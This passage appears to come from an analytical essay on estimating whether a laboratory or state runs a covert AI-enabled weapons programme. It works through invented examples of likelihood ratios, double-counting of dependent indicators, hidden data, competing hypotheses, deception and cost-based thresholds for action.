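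How a score combines its indicators matters as much as the weights. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework from the US Congress's audit office for assessing national competitiveness in AI, explains that some methods let a high value on one indicator make up for a low value on another, while others require a minimum on each. A country with heavy research spending but few AI researchers could score well under the first kind of method and badly under the second.

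For a dangerous capability, taking the minimum of the indicator scores seems more sensible than averaging them, because a project that lacks one essential ingredient may fail however much it has of the others. But a minimum is also easier to cheat, because a laboratory can lower it sharply by hiding a single ingredient. Suppose a laboratory scores 95 for chips, 90 for staff and 80 for access to virus data, which gives an average of 88 and a minimum of 80. If it hides the data well enough to appear to score 5, the average drops to 63 and the minimum to 5.

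### Broad capacity and specific dangers

National scores measure broad capacity, and GAO says its framework is for assessing broad trends rather than changes in particular organisations' software or hardware. A country's rank doesn't show whether any of its laboratories work on pathogens, since the top-ranked country can have none and a low-ranked one can have a small team that does. As Haag points out, DeepSeek's models performed at or near the American level on several benchmarks, but this is weak evidence about China's wider AI economy, and the strength of a country's AI economy is equally weak evidence about what a single developer's models can do.

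Narrowing the subject of a patent search helps less than one might expect. Schmid searched 106,740 AI patents for words connected with cybersecurity. For 2010 to 2019, he found "vulnerability" in 39 Chinese patents and 14 American ones, but "malware" in 13 Chinese and 66 American. He warns that some of these differences may reflect word choice. A patent that mentions vulnerabilities may also describe how to repair them. His method doesn't count technology that a country steals or buys, and he cautions that it may be inaccurate in fields where much progress is secret.

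A more promising approach is to use one indicator to check another. In *Measuring AI Development*, CSET combined counts of papers in a narrow field, such as recognising speakers by their voices, with benchmark results and expert knowledge of that field. If paper counts and benchmark scores both rise, the growth in papers probably reflects real progress. This works for open research but not for secret projects, which would publish neither papers nor scores.

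### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The laboratory that bought 2,000 AI chips, hired four virologists and published nothing for a year gives an analyst three indicators. Suppose again that 5% of such laboratories run a harmful programme, and that the indicators have the frequencies in this table (all invented):

| | Hires virologists | Buys chips | Publishes nothing | All three, if independent | All three, if one expansion explains them |
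|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with a harmful programme | 90% | 80% | 75% | 54% | 62% |
| Other laboratories | 30% | 40% | 50% | 6% | 21% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 9 | about 3 |
| Probability after seeing it | 14% | 10% | 7% | 32% | 14% |

If the indicators are independent within each group of laboratories, the analyst can multiply the ratios to get 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds then rise from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of about 32%.

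But one event could have caused all three indicators. If an investor paid for an expansion into AI, the laboratory would buy chips, recruit virologists and keep quiet until it had filed its patents. The last column assumes that 90% of laboratories with a harmful programme have expanded in this way, along with 30% of the others, and that all the expanding laboratories, and no others, hire virologists. It also assumes that expanding laboratories are more likely to buy chips and keep quiet, whether or not they have a harmful programme, and that such a programme doesn't make either more likely. Once we know from the hiring that a laboratory has expanded, the other two indicators add no further evidence of a harmful programme. The joint ratio therefore stays at 3 and the probability at about 14%.

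In that case, any number of further signs of expansion, such as a new building or a larger electricity bill, would leave the ratio at 3. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators to assess whether AI systems might be conscious, relies partly on this limit. It groups related indicators under a shared feature, so that they can affect the result only through that feature. Because the true relations between indicators would be hard to specify, it still treats those within a group as independent, an assumption it describes as unrealistic. It illustrates double-counting with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it.

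Most real sets of indicators lie between complete independence and a single cause. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) lists several statistical methods for such cases, including one that separates the independent part of each source's error from the part that may be correlated. These methods still require judgement, because someone has to estimate or assume how much the sources overlap.

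### Testing for a shared cause

The simplest test of whether pieces of information are independent is to ask where each one came from. Two intelligence reports that quote the same source are not independent, and *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013), which deals with software for combining military evidence, leaves a human operator to check for this. A shared mistake can reveal copying that isn't otherwise obvious. If three news stories give the same wrong number of chips, they probably have one source.

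That test can't detect a shared cause in the world, such as the investor's money. An analyst can look for one by counting how often the indicators occur together in innocent organisations. In the example, 30%, 40% and 50% of innocent laboratories show the three indicators. If the indicators were independent, about 6% would show all three. If the analyst surveys several hundred ordinary laboratories and finds all three in 21% of them, the indicators are linked.

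Nobody can do the same survey of secret programmes, but the separate frequencies set limits. If 90%, 80% and 75% of such programmes show the indicators, between 45% and 75% must show all three. Dividing by 21% gives a joint ratio between about 2.1 and 3.6, and a probability between 10% and 16%. So counting innocent laboratories can rule out the 32% even though nobody knows how the guilty ones behave in combination. (In practice the separate frequencies for secret programmes are guesses too.)

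The analyst can also limit the comparison to laboratories that, like the suspected one, have recently expanded. If virologists are just as common at those laboratories, hiring them indicates only expansion. Checking when each indicator began helps too. Chip purchases, hiring and silence that all began within weeks of a funding round probably share a cause, but silence that began two years earlier needs a separate explanation.

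Dependence between indicators may not always be a serious problem. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* points to successful uses of decision-aid software in submarine tracking and naval intelligence, and suggests that operators either notice dependent evidence or lose little by missing it. This may be less true of assessing a secret AI programme, because sonar operators may soon learn whether a submarine was there and can correct their methods, while someone assessing the programme may wait decades for the answer.

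Dependence also matters when a search finds nothing. If three methods each have a 50% chance of detecting a hidden data centre, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If the same precaution makes them all fail together, the chance is only 50%. For example, a state might generate its own power to escape a search of the electricity grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for a site with 100,000 H100s.

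Human sources are a valuable addition to technical indicators because they can fail for different reasons. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends rewards for whistleblowers alongside technical searches. An engineer can report a hidden site even if satellite images don't show its cooling towers, though he may be mistaken or lying, as the informant Curveball was about Iraq's mobile laboratories.

### Data that somebody has hidden

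Missing data are common, and GAO describes standard ways to fill the gaps, such as using an average or estimating the value from related indicators. These methods work well when the data are missing for reasons unrelated to their value, but they fail when somebody removed a figure because it was alarming. Suppose nine laboratories list three virologists each, and a tenth takes down its staff page because it employs 20. Filling the gap with the average would put the tenth laboratory's count at three instead of 20.

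A missing indicator can itself be evidence, so ignoring it can be a mistake. If 30% of harmful programmes take down their staff pages but only 10% of innocent laboratories do, a missing page has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a harmful programme. But the analyst shouldn't multiply that by the ratio for publishing nothing if the same new confidentiality rule caused both.

Missing data from one country also distort comparisons with others. Haag observes that when China stopped submitting its supercomputers to the Top500 list, other countries' share of the world's computing power began to look larger than it was. Chip smuggling also tends to make estimates of China's capacity too low. But Haag cites local reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources stood idle, so a count of installed machines could overstate what China was using. Analysts therefore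 can't correct for secrecy just by raising every Chinese figure.

### Four explanations for one laboratory

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst using this method lists the possible explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and looks mainly for evidence that counts against an explanation. Most American agencies neglected this comparison when they assessed Iraq's aluminium tubes.

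For the invented laboratory, the table might look like this:

| Observation | Commercial growth | Safety work | Defensive research | Offensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 2,000 AI chips | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Hires four virologists | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Publishes nothing for a year | Fits | Possible | Fits | Fits |
| Publishes a system card with virology tests | Possible | Fits | Poor fit | Poor fit |
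| Takes money from a defence ministry | Possible | Possible | Fits | Fits |
| Applies for a patent on an antiviral drug | Fits | Poor fit | Possible | Poor fit |
| Gives no results to any customer, regulator or health agency | Possible | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits |

The chips and the virologists are consistent with all four explanations, so they don't help to choose between them. They could still raise the probability of a harmful programme from 5% to 14%, because many laboratories do none of these four things and would show neither sign.

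Defence funding makes commercial growth a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the research is defensive or offensive. The best evidence of that is who receives the results, since research meant to protect people is of little use if no health agency or vaccine maker ever sees it. Who receives the results is also the hardest of these facts for an outsider to establish.

The table is more useful with numbers. Suppose that after the first three observations the analyst assigns probabilities of 60% to commercial growth, 16% to defensive research, 14% to an offensive programme and 10% to safety work. Suppose the chance of an antiviral patent application becoming public within three years is 50% under commercial growth, 20% under defensive research, 5% under an offensive programme and 2% under safety work. If an application appears, the probability of an offensive programme falls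 to about 2%. If none appears, it rises to about 20%. The patent evidence is more informative here than the chips and the silence together because its likelihood differs so much between the explanations.

The method has weaknesses. Two analysts may disagree about what counts as a poor fit, and an analyst who just counts the marks in each column repeats the mistake of treating dependent indicators as independent. More than one explanation can also be true. Biopreparat made both medicines and weapons, so proof of its civilian work did not rule out weapons work. The analyst should also assign some probability to an explanation that nobody has thought of.

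### Deception and bluffing

A hostile laboratory that knew about the table could apply for an antiviral patent as cover. If offensive programmes did this 25% of the time instead of 5%, an application would lower the probability only from 14% to about 9%. The best defence is to prefer observations that are expensive to fake. A patent application backed by years of real drug trials costs far more than a press release about a drug.

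Some organisations exaggerate their strength rather than conceal it. By most accounts, the Soviet air force flew the same heavy bombers past foreign guests more than once at a 1955 air show near Moscow. American estimates of the future bomber fleet then rose far above the number the Soviet Union built.

Whether an organisation is more likely to exaggerate or understate its capabilities depends on its audience. A start-up looking for investors has reason to exaggerate, and so does a government that wants to deter an attack. A government that fears sabotage has reason to understate its progress. AI Frontiers predicts that China would do so if the United States threatened to disable any project that got too far ahead, and calls this rational but destabilising. Under such a threat, a Chinese statement that a model had failed would be poor evidence that it had.

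Exaggeration is easier to expose than concealment, because an observer can ask for a demonstration. Continued refusal would then count against the claim.

Innocent organisations also adapt to known indicators. If a regulator announced that hiring virologists would trigger an inspection, hostile laboratories would use contractors or change the job title. Some ordinary companies would stop hiring virologists, even for useful safety work, to avoid inspections. The analyst's earlier measurements of how often each group hires virologists would then be out of date. China's vulnerability database showed how quickly this can happen after an indicator is published.

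Keeping the indicators secret would slow this down, but would also prevent outsiders from checking them. As a compromise, analysts could publish their general method and deposit the exact list of indicators with an independent auditor, who could later confirm that the analysts had not chosen them to fit the result. For the same reason, analysts should estimate the frequencies again every year or so. *Espionage in Our AI Future* argues that AI-generated noise will make human sources more important. That seems plausible, although AI could also help a false source write a more convincing story.

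### When to act

A probability doesn't tell a government what to do. That also depends on what each mistake would cost. If acting against an innocent laboratory does harm *F*, and acting against a guilty one prevents harm *M*, then acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above:

threshold = F ÷ (F + M)

With invented costs, the same laboratory could justify one response but not another:

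| Response | Harm if the laboratory is innocent (F) | Harm prevented if it is guilty (M) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate quietly | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Accuse it in public | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Sabotage it | 450 | 50 | 90% |

At 14%, the government should investigate but not accuse. An analyst who wrongly multiplied the three ratios would report 32%, and the government would publicly accuse a laboratory that had about a six in seven chance of being innocent. The formula also sets the threshold too low if the action might not work. If an accusation stops only half of the programmes it exposes, *M* falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 44%.

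A false accusation can also help create the danger it warns of. A government may start a weapons programme if it learns that others suspect it of having one, or if it believes that they have one themselves. Ken Alibek has said that while working at Biopreparat he believed the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme, and that he changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991.

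The formula becomes dangerous when somebody thinks that missing a programme would mean losing everything. If *M* for sabotage rises from 50 to 10,000, the threshold falls from 90% to about 4%, and the 14% laboratory becomes a target. AI Frontiers describes how this could lead to a spiral in which each side strikes first because it expects the other to. But attacking a nuclear-armed rival by mistake could be just as disastrous as missing its programme, and if *F* is also 10,000, the threshold rises to 50%. A government also rarely has to choose between striking and doing nothing, since it can often wait and collect more evidence. How long it can safely wait depends on how fast the rival might advance, which is disputed.

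*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises, with 119 participants, that put officials in this position. The scenario began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. The participants' views of the threat and the responses they recommended consistently depended on a few judgements. These included whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely, whether to restrict models or concentrate on particular actors, and what should count as a threshold for escalation or deterrence. So better indicators alone would not have settled the disagreements.

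The participants' highest-priority need was better biological surveillance and early warning. This fits the formula well because looking for outbreaks doesn't require accusing anyone and also helps against natural diseases. Its *F* is therefore small, and a government can justify it even when an attack is very unlikely. Patching software and watching networks for intruders have the same advantage in cyber.

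*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes cyber exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a simulated AI-enabled crisis. Real cabinets also have to weigh the harm a wrong decision could do, so an analyst who gives them only a verdict has in effect chosen the threshold for acting for them. Neither set of exercises can show how ministers would behave when a mistake had real consequences.

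### How to report the result

An analyst should report a range, a date, the strongest alternative explanation and an observation that would change the result. The range should cover uncertainty about the prior as well as the indicators. For the invented laboratory, uncertainty about how the indicators overlap gave a range of 10% to 16%. If the 5% prior could reasonably be from 2% to 10%, the full range is about 4% to 28%. GAO recommends changing one assumption at a time to find out which matters most. In this example the prior matters most. Changing it alone moves the result from about 6% to 25%, so more research on how common such programmes are would help more than another count of the laboratory's chips.

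A wide range can still support a clear decision. Any value from 4% to 28% is high enough to justify a quiet investigation but too low for a public accusation, although 28% is only just too low.

An estimate should appear next to the conditions it depends on. The AI Futures Project stated the conditions behind its estimate of covert Chinese compute, but readers discussing its follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, still disagreed about what the median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents meant. One treated it as the computing power a secret project would have, and a reply pointed out that the figure did not yet allow for detection. The group's published range added to the confusion because it covers only chips acquired without clear evidence of a violation.

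A finding on the invented laboratory could be as short as this:

As of 1 December 2026, the probability that the laboratory runs an offensive biological programme is between 4% and 28%, with a best estimate of 14%. Commercial growth is the most likely explanation, at about 60%. The estimate assumes that the chips, the hiring and the silence share one cause. A published patent application for an antiviral drug would lower the probability of an offensive programme to between 2% and 9%, depending on how often such programmes file patents as cover. Evidence that no customer, regulator or health agency receives the results would raise it.
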